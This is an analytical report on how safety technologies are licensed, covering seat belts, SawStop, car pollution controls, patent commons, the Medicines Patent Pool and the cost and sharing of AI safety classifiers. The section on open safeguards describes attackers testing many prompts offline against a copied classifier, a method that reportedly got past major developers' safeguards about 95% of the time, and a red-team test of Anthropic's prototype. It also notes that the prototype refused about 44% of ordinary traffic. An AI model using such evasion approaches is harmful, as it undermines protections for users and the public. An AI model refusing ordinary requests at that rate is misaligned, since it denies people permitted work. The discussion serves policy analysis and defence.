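The change in demand is the best explanation. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, and hospitals became more likely to replace their CT scanners. Manufacturers added simple features such as dose alerts. They also revived an old method of constructing images that allowed much lower doses. The method was slower and produced worse images, which was something like a running cost, but manufacturers developed it anyway once buyers wanted lower doses.

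However, patients and hospitals were mostly paying to protect themselves, so the case provides little evidence about methods whose benefits go to strangers. It also provides mixed evidence on whether an accident at one firm hurts its rivals. Concern spread to the whole type of machine, and firms with no part in the accidents also developed safer products. But among the leading producers, only GE, which had made the scanners involved in the first accidents, had a negative share price reaction.

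Lawsuits also push firms towards safer designs, though sometimes slowly. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was a defendant in a major case, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to market a new product of the type in dispute. Applications recovered afterwards, patenting did not fall, and the devices firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

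Part of the delay may come from the lawsuits. A redesign can serve as evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise firms to be careful about changing a product while a case is open. A firm could hesitate to adopt a safety method for the same reason, even if the method would reduce its liability in the long run.

Weaker liability does not necessarily encourage innovation, either. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell in American states that made it harder to sue doctors, compared with states that kept their rules. Doctors who face less risk of a lawsuit have less reason to want safer equipment.

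Who has to pay for harm can affect whether companies keep supplying a technology. In *When does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2018) studied lawsuits filed against the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied material for jaw implants, after the implants' manufacturer went bankrupt. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants because the possible damages far exceeded the profit on such sales, and innovation in many kinds of implants fell sharply. The owner of a safety method could face a similar choice if courts held it responsible for its licensees' accidents. A low licence fee would encourage adoption but leave the owner little income to set against a large claim.

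## What happened when earlier safety and environmental technologies were licensed?

Owners of earlier safety and environmental technologies have charged royalties for them, swapped them with competitors or given them away. Five such cases offer only a rough check on the theory, because they differ from one another in several ways at once and the best statistical evidence covers just the last two.

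### Volvo's seat belt

In the late 1950s few carmakers installed seat belts, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. The belts that existed ran either over the hips or diagonally across the body, and were not very safe or comfortable. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a belt with three anchor points that ran across both the hips and the upper body. Volvo began fitting it in the front seats of two models in 1959.

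Volvo then let other carmakers use the seatbelt design for free, though accounts differ on when. *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent* (Berg, 2022) dates the offer to 10 July 1962, the date of the American patent. *Nils Bohlin* (Lemelson-MIT) places the decision around 1963, when every Volvo already had front seat belts.

A patent owner that competes with its licensees would normally prefer to charge a royalty, which brings in money and raises its rivals' costs. Volvo gave up both advantages, but they may have been small. The Swedish patent office at first doubted whether Bohlin should get a patent, because another kind of three-point belt already existed. A rival facing a high royalty might have found a different design.

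The standard histories don't record how many of Volvo's rivals fitted the three-point belt before the law required it. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by up to 75%. Lemelson-MIT credits the study with helping to persuade the US and several other governments to require three-point belts in front seats. The American requirement took effect in 1968, according to *Automotive History 101* by University Volvo, a Volvo dealer.

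The requirement came nine years after the belt first appeared in a Volvo. If free access had been enough to put the belt in every car, governments would have had little reason to require it. Volvo's accident study may have increased adoption as much as its patent policy did, because it gave regulators evidence they could act on.

Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* attributes over a million saved lives to the company's decision to waive its seat belt patent. Volvo is crediting the waiver with what seat belt laws achieved, and assuming that other carmakers would not otherwise have fitted a good belt.

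The belt was also easy to share. An engineer could see how it worked by looking at it, and it protected the people who bought the car, so manufacturers were not adding the cost of a feature that mostly benefited strangers.

### SawStop's brake

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat surface. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated in its proposed *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* that hospital emergency departments treated 33,400 table-saw injuries in 2015, of which about 30,800 probably involved contact with the blade. *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* put table-saw amputations at roughly 11 a day, almost a fifth of all amputations reported for consumer products.

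Steve Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, developed a table saw brake called SawStop. It detects the electrical change when skin touches the blade and stops the blade within milliseconds. This saves the finger but usually destroys the blade and the brake.

Gass spent several years trying to license the brake to saw manufacturers, without reaching an agreement. *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic* recounts that Gass and his partners then asked the CPSC in 2003 to require such technology on every table saw. They began selling their own saw in 2004, which made SawStop, the technology's owner, a competitor of the other manufacturers.

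The fullest account of the terms comes from an opponent, the Power Tool Institute, a trade group in which five of the nine members make table saws. Its *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* reports that SawStop asked for 8% of the retail price of every saw with the brake, plus other terms that the institute calls onerous and unrelated to safety. The 8% rate is somewhat above the range of 0.5% to 5% that WIPO reports for many royalties.

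A royalty on the whole price can still take a large part of what a safety feature adds to that price. If the brake allowed a manufacturer to sell a $400 saw for $500, an 8% royalty would be $40, leaving $60 to pay for the brake and for redesigning the saw around it. If customers would pay only $40 more, the royalty would be $35.20, leaving $4.80, and the manufacturer would almost certainly lose money on each saw.

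The institute estimates that each activation of the brake also costs the saw's owner $155 to $210, made up of $60 to $80 for a new blade and $95 to $130 for a new brake cartridge. It claims that a typical saw activates more than once a year, including false alarms. The institute is an interested party, and some of those activations will have saved a finger, but customers who have never had an accident may notice only the expense.

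As with medical devices, manufacturers may also have worried that a safer model would count as evidence against their older ones in court.

### How a safety rule strengthened the patent holder

In 2017 the CPSC proposed requiring that table saws cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a stand-in for a finger approaching the blade at one metre per second, according to Fine Homebuilding's *CPSC Proposes New Safety Rule for Tablesaws* (2017). Manufacturers could choose how to meet the requirement, but only SawStop and Bosch had suitable technology. SawStop held more than 100 related patents, according to Miller and Yarborough, who analysed the proposal at George Washington University. It was also suing to stop Bosch from selling its version, and Fine Homebuilding reported a recent ruling that Bosch's saw infringed SawStop's patents.

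A legal requirement can raise the amount a firm will pay for a licence. In the two-firm market of the previous section, each firm earns 16 before it considers any safety method. Suppose a saw brake costs nothing to make or run, and customers will not pay more for a saw that has one. Without a rule, a firm would pay nothing for a licence. If the law banned saws without the brake, a firm would need a licence to stay in the market. The brake's owner could then charge it up to 16 to operate alongside a licensed rival, which is the firm's whole profit, even though the brake adds nothing to that profit.

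Rival manufacturers made this argument to the CPSC. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes a submission that attributes to Gass the words "tried to patent everything that we could". Stanley Black & Decker asked that any rule come with a commitment from SawStop to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* reports that two U.S. representatives introduced a bill in April 2024 to delay the rule until five years after SawStop's patents had expired or become open to other manufacturers. Most of the patents had already expired by late 2023.

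SawStop (2024) responded by promising to give up US patent 9,724,840, which it said opponents had identified as their main obstacle. The promise would take effect only when a rule did. The promise removed one objection to the rule but gave manufacturers no reason to adopt the brake without the rule.

On 20 August 2025 the CPSC announced that it would withdraw the proposed rule, along with several others that it said no longer matched its priorities, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. The condition for SawStop's pledge therefore remains unmet. Bills in California and Illinois had also stalled, according to ENR.

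The high royalty only partly explains more than twenty years of low uptake. SawStop's patents did reduce supply, since they blocked Bosch, which was willing to build a saw with this kind of protection. But the other large manufacturers opposed the rule even after SawStop offered to give up the patent they complained about most. They would still have had to redesign their cheapest saws and charge more for them.

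### The carmakers' free cross-licence

In 1955, American carmakers agreed through their trade association to share patents on pollution-control equipment without royalties. This arrangement, in which firms license their patents to each other, is called a cross-licence.

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the government alleged that they had conspired for sixteen years to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from other companies.

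The cross-licence would help spread a technology by making any device that one firm developed available to all the others at no charge, but it would also weaken the incentive to develop one. Suppose two carmakers each earn 16, developing a device would cost 10, and the government will require the device once someone makes it work. Without the cross-licence, the inventor can refuse its rival a licence and be the only seller. It then earns 36, or 26 after the cost of development, so inventing pays.

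Under the free cross-licence, both firms can meet the new requirement, and the inventor ends up with 16 − 10 = 6. It would have kept its 16 if it had not invented the device. Its rival has the same reason not to invent, so the government has no working device to require. In this example, the agreement protects each firm from the predicament SawStop's competitors faced, but it also removes the reward for inventing the device first.

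Outside inventors could still disrupt the arrangement. The government claimed that the carmakers installed one set of controls only because outside companies had developed similar devices. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, a report from the period, names two outside firms with exhaust devices, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry. The carmakers rejected both firms' systems and adopted two of their own.

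The government also alleged that the carmakers used the cross-licence to hold down what they paid for outsiders' patents. Buying as a group would have greatly weakened an outside owner's bargaining position. In the earlier example of three firms, the owner collected 45 in fixed fees for a process that raised the firms' combined profit by only 21, because each firm feared being the one without it. If the three firms had negotiated together, they would not have had this fear and would have paid at most 21, or nothing for a device that brought them no profit.

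The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler argued that the suit would discourage firms from working together on pollution. This is a reasonable point, since four separate research programmes can waste money duplicating each other's work.

The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, without a court deciding who was right, and the judgment took effect on 29 October 1969. The settlement barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A later revision, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), states that the parties again agreed to its terms without a trial or any finding of fact.

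States and cities then brought their own suits, which also produced no proof of delay. In the 1973 ruling *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge recorded that the plaintiffs were not trying to prove any specific delay or any conspiracy to stop outside manufacturers from developing devices. The Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) reports that an appeals court dismissed suits by 22 states and other plaintiffs in 1976.

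The case is weak evidence that free sharing slowed development, because carmakers had a good reason to move slowly even without an agreement. A driver who paid for a cleaner car got almost none of the cleaner air. The devices cost up to $50 each, according to *Time*. They were standard equipment by early 1969, after years of growing government pressure. Los Angeles County and then California tried to regulate exhaust, and their rules became the basis for federal ones, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*. The early Californian programme achieved less than its supporters had hoped, and the state responded with stricter standards.

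### Free patents that few firms noticed

In January 2008 several large multinational companies set up the Eco-Patent Commons, an online collection of environmental patents. Anyone could search it and use the inventions for free without asking for a licence, as Trellis' *Growing Eco-Patent Commons Truly Promote Green Innovation* explains. To be included, a patent only had to cover an invention that benefited the environment, either directly, like equipment for treating emissions, or indirectly, like a manufacturing process that used less energy.

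The commons eventually included 248 patents on 94 inventions. The companies still owned the patents and paid the fees to keep them in force. They could usually withdraw permission to use the patents from a firm that sued them over its own patents.

Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2019), in *Pledging Patents for the Public Good*, used statistical analysis and interviews with people involved to study what became of the Eco-Patent Commons, which closed in 2016. Their companion paper, *Green Technology Diffusion*, reports that the commons did not increase the spread of the pledged inventions. In 2013, Hall and Helmers had judged that the patents had the potential to encourage that spread.

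Measuring use was difficult because nobody had to sign a licence or report anything. The researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, mainly later patents that cited the pledged ones. A factory could have used an invention without appearing in that evidence, so the result is better evidence about further invention than about everyday use. The interviews also found problems with how the commons was organised, which supports the result.

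The commons may have failed for several reasons. Companies chose which patents to pledge, and they had little reason to give away one that earned money or gave them an advantage. The commons also offered patents without the owners' know-how. Even with a free licence, adopters still had to pay to install cleaner equipment. In an early study of the project, Hall and Helmers (2011) pointed out that the benefits of such equipment go largely to people who do not bear the cost.

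### The Medicines Patent Pool

The largest case is the Medicines Patent Pool, which covers drugs for HIV and other diseases in poorer countries. In a patent pool, several owners let one body license their patents, usually as a bundle. The Medicines Patent Pool began in 2010 with money from Unitaid, a global health organisation. It negotiates with drug companies for permission to license their patents, then offers standard licences to manufacturers of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies sold without the original brand name.

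The Medicines Patent Pool licenses drugs on generous terms. Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, found that more than 60% of its licences were royalty-free. About 30% required a royalty to the patent owner, typically 5% of net sales. For the rest, the pool collected the royalty and gave it to HIV organisations in the country that had paid it. Any qualified manufacturer could apply, and a licence covered up to 131 countries.

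ViiV, which owned the HIV drug dolutegravir, set its royalty according to each country's income. KnowledgeGov's *Analysis of ViiV MPP License* (2014) lists rates of 5% for India, Vietnam and the Philippines, 7.5% for Indonesia and Egypt, and 10% for Turkmenistan. Sales in most other countries covered by the licence were royalty-free. ViiV could charge more in richer markets without relying on licensees to describe themselves accurately, because a licensee cannot hide which country it sells in.

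Infojustice puts the price of generic dolutegravir treatment at $75 per patient per year, so a 5% royalty comes to $3.75. It is much more critical of a later licence for four upper-middle-income countries. That licence allowed only three generic manufacturers, kept the royalty secret and was likely to result in a price of $400 to $500.

### More licences, but few extra launches

Galasso and Schankerman studied 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. They compared how licensing changed when a drug joined the pool for a particular country with how it changed over the same years for drugs and countries outside the pool. Among the drug-country pairs that joined, 9% had at least one licence before joining and 87% did afterwards. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that joining raised the chance of a licence by 66 percentage points.

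Drugs that joined the pool might have attracted more licensees anyway. Galasso and Schankerman therefore also compared drugs within the pool's list of 83 products that it wanted in 2010. The pool negotiated over all of them but obtained only 38.5%. Joining raised the chance of a licence by 60 percentage points compared with the drugs for which negotiations failed.

They also compared countries just above and below the World Bank's income line for upper-middle-income countries, because drug companies often used it to decide which countries to include. Within $500 of the line, the pool covered 56% of cases below it and 18% above it. They estimated from a somewhat wider band that the pool added about six licences per drug and country within three years. Three methods with different weaknesses thus indicate that the pool greatly increased licensing.

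Sales rose much less than licensing did. Galasso and Schankerman estimated that the chance of a licence rose from 0.11 to 0.84, but the chance of a licensee launching the drug rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. The sales data covered 32 countries, mostly middle-income ones outside sub-Saharan Africa.

Their explanation is that a licence from the pool covers many countries at once. Suppose a manufacturer would make $2 million by launching a drug in country A and lose $1 million in country B. If a licence for A alone costs $0.5 million to negotiate, the manufacturer buys it and launches there. With the pool, it pays perhaps $0.1 million for a licence that covers both countries but still launches only in A. The number of licensed countries doubles, but the number of launches stays the same.

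The pool makes a difference when a launch is barely worthwhile. If the manufacturer would make $0.3 million in country A, it would spend $0.1 million to negotiate a licence, but not $0.5 million.

Launches also took time. Dolutegravir entered the pool in April 2014, and two large manufacturers, Cipla and Mylan, had licences by July. They did not apply for World Health Organization approval of their versions until November 2016, and shipped nothing to developing countries before spring 2017. The original owners tended to withdraw from countries that the pool covered. In the first four years, the chance that anyone sold the drug there fell by about 5 percentage points, though the drop shrank each year. From the fifth year, the quantity sold rose by about 61%.

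In *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (2019), the economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang made a similar before-and-after comparison, but of drugs bought by public buyers. According to UMass Amherst, she found that adding a drug to the pool raised the generic share of supply in a country by about seven percentage points. The effect was larger where the drug had a patent, as one would expect if the licence was responsible. She also found slightly more clinical trials and new drug approvals, so the low royalties did not visibly discourage research.

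The two studies' estimates of the pool's value differ widely. *TRIPS to Where?*, a review of research on drug licensing, reports Wang's estimate that consumers gained $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion between 2010 and 2017, while the pool cost $33 million to run. Galasso and Schankerman's rough calculation came to $27 million, which they call an extreme lower bound. Much of the gap arises because Galasso and Schankerman's sales figures leave out sub-Saharan Africa, where international donors pay for much of the HIV treatment and where Wang's purchasing data are strongest.

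The Medicines Patent Pool (2026) reports that its licences have led to the delivery of more than 60 billion doses, with a staff of fewer than 50. By about 2024, generic dolutegravir had reached 24 million people in 128 countries, according to Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *ViiV Healthcare and Medicines Patent Pool announce major milestone*. These totals cover everything licensees supplied, including doses that patients might have received without the pool. ViiV also licensed one dolutegravir manufacturer directly, and the World Health Organization recommended the drug.

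Even this well-studied case does not show whether the royalty mattered. Galasso and Schankerman point out that each drug company in their data charged the same royalty on all its drugs, so they could not separate the effect of a 5% royalty from the effects of other differences between the companies.

### Price, running cost, know-how and law

| Technology | Charge to other firms | Other costs of using it | Know-how | Legal requirement | Uptake by other firms |
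| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seat belt | None | A belt for each seat | Easy to copy | Yes, from 1968 in the US | Required on new US cars; earlier pace unknown |
| Table-saw brake | 8% of retail price, according to opponents | Redesign, parts and $155–$210 per activation | Saws needed redesigning | Proposed, then withdrawn | Very low |
| Car pollution controls | None between carmakers | Up to $50 per device | Carmakers shared it | State, then federal | Standard equipment by 1969 |
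| Eco-Patent Commons | None | Varied | Patents only | None attached to the patents | No measurable increase |
| Medicines Patent Pool | Usually none, otherwise mostly 5–10% | Production, approval and distribution | Experienced manufacturers | Approval to sell, no duty to adopt | Many more licences, slightly more launches |

The royalty rate explains little of the difference between these cases. SawStop reportedly asked for a royalty within the range that ViiV charged for dolutegravir, yet generic drug manufacturers took licences and saw manufacturers did not. One reason is that generic manufacturers could not legally sell a patented drug without a licence, so they paid the royalty on entirely new business. Saw manufacturers already had a product to sell and would have paid 8% of the saw's full price to add one feature.

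It also mattered whether the owner competed with its licensees. The French research centre CERDI (2026) notes that drug companies usually sold little in the countries the pool covered. They therefore lost few sales by licensing generic manufacturers there, while SawStop was strengthening its direct rivals.

The drug licences worked better than the free environmental patents partly because the pool chose manufacturers that already knew how to make drugs and could meet quality standards. Even so, dolutegravir took about three years to go from licence to shipment. Wang writes in The Conversation's *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system* that for drugs derived from biological sources, the owner often needs to pass on manufacturing details as well as a patent licence. The pool helped set up a centre in South Africa to teach manufacturers how to make mRNA vaccines.

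Widespread use is most clearly linked to legal requirements, but these worked best when no single firm controlled the means of complying. Volvo had already opened its patent when the American seat belt rule came in, so rivals didn't have to worry about royalties. SawStop made its patent offer two decades after it first asked for a rule, and for much of that time opponents had cited its patents as a reason not to have one. A patent owner that wants a safety requirement would probably do better to settle its licence terms first.

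Seat belts, saw brakes and HIV drugs mainly protect the people who use them. Only the pollution controls and the environmental patents mostly benefited others, as many AI safety methods do. Firms could share patents for free in both of those cases, but there is no good evidence in either case that free patents led to more use without pressure from regulators.

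## On what terms do AI safety methods circulate now?

AI developers publish some of their safety methods, give others away as finished tools, charge per use for others, and keep the rest secret. One method can circulate on several of these terms at once. OpenAI keeps its safety-checking system private but gives away gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built on the same approach. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) charges customers to run that model on its computers.

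### Published techniques

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about improving the human feedback that developers use in training, and another 24% was about working out what a model's internal calculations mean.

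Anyone can read these papers, but they do not supply a working tool. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer screening system in detail, including the training formulas and the exact weights for combining the scores from its two stages. However, the second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic does not release. A rival would have to train its own classifier on its own examples of harmful and harmless conversations.

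The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations. A rival would have to train a new probe for its own model. A company that only rents access to another firm's model can't see those calculations, so it can't build a probe. The published technique is therefore useful mainly to firms that run their own models.

### Free tools and their conditions

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Both are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. A developer can change the rules the model applies by editing a written policy, whereas with an ordinary classifier the developer would have to collect new examples and retrain.

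OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source tools for online safety. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. The Apache 2.0 licence supports this by giving users permanent permission to copy and modify the software and to use any of the contributors' patents that it relies on. Users who sue, claiming that the software infringes their own patents, lose the patent permission. But the licence does not oblige OpenAI to keep improving the model, and a safeguard can lose value as attackers find new ways around it.

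A developer also has to know what to write in the policy. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. On 24 March 2026 the company released a set of ready-made policies through ROOST, covering six kinds of risk to teenagers, such as dangerous challenges and violent roleplay. The Eco-Patent Commons left out this sort of know-how. However, OpenAI notes that the policies do not reflect the full extent of its internal safeguards.

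Some free tools come with conditions. Meta released Llama Guard 4, a model that screens text and images, in April 2025 under its Llama 4 licence. The licence costs nothing, but a company needs separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. Very few companies are that large, but they include some of Meta's strongest competitors, the firms to which it has the most reason to refuse a licence. The condition could be hard to enforce because it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights.

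### Services priced by the use

Cloud companies sell screening as a service and usually charge for it by use, much like a per-use royalty. In August 2026 AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* listed a price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units for filters that block harmful content, and another $0.15 for filters that block topics chosen by the customer. A text unit is a message, or part of one, of up to 1,000 characters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80% and 85%, which implies earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.00.

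Google Cloud's Model Armor is free for the first 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a month and then costs $0.10 per million. Microsoft charges by the number of text records, with 5,000 a month free. OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation service, which checks text and images for harmful content.

AWS gives the example of a customer support chatbot that receives 200-character questions and gives 1,500-character answers. AWS rounds each message up to a whole number of text units, so it charges for three units per exchange. The table compares prices for the same chatbot, assuming four characters per token and, for gpt-oss-safeguard, a 500-token policy and 200 tokens of reasoning per check. The last two columns compare the cost of screening with the cost of generating the answers. At AWS's prices, generating the answers for a million exchanges would cost about $5,775 with Claude Sonnet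 5 and $506 with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Screening service | Cost per million exchanges | Added to the cost of Claude Sonnet 5 | Added to the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| Google Model Armor | $42 | 0.7% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on AWS | $105 | 1.8% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on AWS | $259 | 4.5% | 51% |
| AWS content filters | $450 | 8% | 89% |
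| AWS content and topic filters | $900 | 16% | 178% |

These services check for different things, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value. A real chatbot also has to process instructions and earlier messages, which would change the percentages. But a fixed price per check adds proportionally more to the cost of cheap products. A firm using the cheaper model with AWS's two filters would spend more on screening than on generating answers.

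### What a free method costs to run

A firm with a free licence still pays to run the safety method. In the earlier two-firm example, that running cost discouraged adoption just as much as a royalty of the same size. The best public measurements of running costs come from Anthropic's screening systems.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the first version's running cost at 23.7%, based on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and estimated costs per token, assuming an efficient setup. For a developer that spends $100 million a year on inference (running trained models for users), that version would cost $23.7 million a year. Anthropic estimates the 2026 version's running cost at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, which would be about $1 million a year for the same developer.

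Cunningham and colleagues compare the older design with three newer ones. The dollar figures below come from applying their ratios to the original 23.7%. These are rough estimates because the older system in this comparison was not identical to the one measured in 2025.

| Design | Computing compared with the older system | Yearly cost on $100 million of inference | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
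| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system, which checks questions and answers separately | 100% | $23.7 million | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | $35.6 million | 8.9 |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8% | $6.6 million | 8.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | $0.8 million | 5.1 |

The design that used the least computation was also the hardest to break, although its score is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. It uses little computation because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and adds almost none itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

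The 1% figure would be higher for a cheaper model. If a model cost a fifth as much to run as Claude Opus 4 and the screening cost the same, the screening would add about 5%.

The owner of a method can waive the royalty but can reduce the running cost only by improving the method. In this example, the newer design saves the developer over $22 million a year compared with the first version. Anthropic may have encouraged adoption more by publishing that design than it could have by waiving a licence fee.

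Other methods are still expensive. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used 16% of total computing, which adds 19% to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns what the risks are. It also runs some checks in the background so that users don't have to wait.

Better hardware could reduce these costs further. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip for small models, including those that screen a larger model's traffic. The chip would use an estimated 690 times less energy per token than an Nvidia B300 chip serving the same number of users. This estimate comes from detailed circuit simulations, since nobody has made the chip yet.

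### Patents and pledges

When OpenAI started in 2015, its founders promised that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world" (quoted in Mondaq). By August 2024 the company had nine granted US patents, some granted as little as nine or ten months after application, according to IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024). The most obvious reason for this speed, according to IPKat, was that OpenAI wanted to enforce its patents or use them in licensing negotiations.

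OpenAI then made a narrower promise, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates to 11 October 2024. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only "defensively". The pledge does not protect anyone who threatens or sues OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

The last exception is the most worrying for a competitor, because the pledge does not define harm. The law firm MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) criticises the exceptions as very broad. Crouch (2024) suggests that the pledge may be more of a public relations move than a meaningful commitment. It is also unclear whether the pledge is legally binding, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*.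 Ghosh adds that OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. A rival using one of OpenAI's safety tools is much safer with an Apache licence than with the pledge.

Anthropic's patent collection is small. PatentVest, which sells patent services, counts about 17 patent families (groups of related patents on one invention) and reports that Anthropic originally filed only about one of them. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counts 61 individual patents and applications, mainly in networking, software and computer systems.

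These counts do not show whether either company has patented a safety method, and patent applications usually stay unpublished for about 18 months. PatentVest notes that OpenAI published some of its work years ago, so no one can patent that work now. PatentVest also says OpenAI keeps some of the rest as trade secrets. Secrecy is currently probably a bigger obstacle than patents for a rival that wants to copy a safety method.

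### Why developers publish or withhold safety work

Delaney and colleagues identify three business reasons for doing safety research. A reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers, some of the research will help it comply with regulations, and some safety methods make a product more useful. Reputation is also a reason to publish, since customers and potential employees cannot give a company credit for work they have never heard of.

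AI companies withhold safety research partly for commercial reasons. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Details of some defences could help attackers or foreign governments. Researchers may also have more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to spend time writing a paper.

Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies in a given case. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Neither account shows that a company withheld a finished safety method to keep it from rivals, and the embargo covered more than safety research.

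Competition can also encourage a company to share. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's new safety tools* that some people suspected OpenAI of releasing gpt-oss-safeguard partly to weaken one of Anthropic's advantages. Business customers liked Anthropic's models partly because of their reputation for stronger safety controls, and a July 2025 estimate put Anthropic's share of business use at 32% and OpenAI's at 25%. If customers choose a supplier for its safeguards, a competitor can reduce that supplier's advantage by giving similar ones away. This is an incentive to share, whether or not it motivated OpenAI. In the standard licensing model, by contrast, a competing owner normally wants to be paid for making its rivals stronger.

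### Can attackers learn from open safeguards?

Open safeguards help attackers as well as defenders, as the AI safety professor David Krueger told Nolan. Someone with a copy of a classifier can try hundreds of thousands of prompts on their own computer until one gets through, and the company they plan to attack won't see the failed attempts. Attacks developed on open models also sometimes work on closed ones, so releasing a safeguard could make other companies' products less safe, even if those companies never use it.

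Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepts that sharing defences may do some harm in the short term, but argues that it strengthens them in the long term because more people can find and fix their weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replies that determined attackers are likely to succeed anyway. His team had recently come across a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. An open classifier can still help developers stop less determined attackers.

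Trager's argument is convincing for safeguards that are already easy to get past, but it weakens as safeguards improve. If skilled attackers rarely get past a closed system, giving them a copy to practise on could do much more damage.

A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the design and keeping the trained classifier private. In Anthropic's 2025 test, about 183 active participants tried to get past a prototype after the researchers described its architecture to them. They submitted 113 reports, but no participant obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it much too strict for a commercial product.

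The risk also depends on what the tool is for. A platform that wants to filter insults or scams can probably accept that a few clever users will get through. One successful request for help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so there is a much stronger case for keeping the classifiers that block such requests private.

### Downloads and actual use

There is little public evidence of how many products use these methods. OpenAI names SafetyKit, Tomoro and Discord among the early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard, but a company can test a model without using it in a product. Mavroudis thought the model had been well received and would be useful to small companies that could not train their own. AWS offers the model in regions from Mumbai to São Paulo, which suggests AWS expects some demand.

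Download counts would not show how widely a safety model is used, because an automated system may download the same model many times and a single copy can screen messages for millions of people. As with the Eco-Patent Commons, users do not have to register or report anything. ROOST set up a community where people who use open models for safety can share results, which could produce better evidence if members report what they have deployed.

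OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a large platform that already has one may have little reason to switch. Low uptake would therefore not necessarily mean that companies were neglecting safety.

The clearest evidence of use comes from the companies that developed the methods. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, in its image generator and its video generator Sora 2, and as part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic tested its newer screening on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

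There is much less evidence that rivals use each other's methods. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI, like Anthropic, screens conversations in two stages, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether the conversation is about biology. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for attempts to get around the safeguards, and the two companies may have arrived at similar designs independently.

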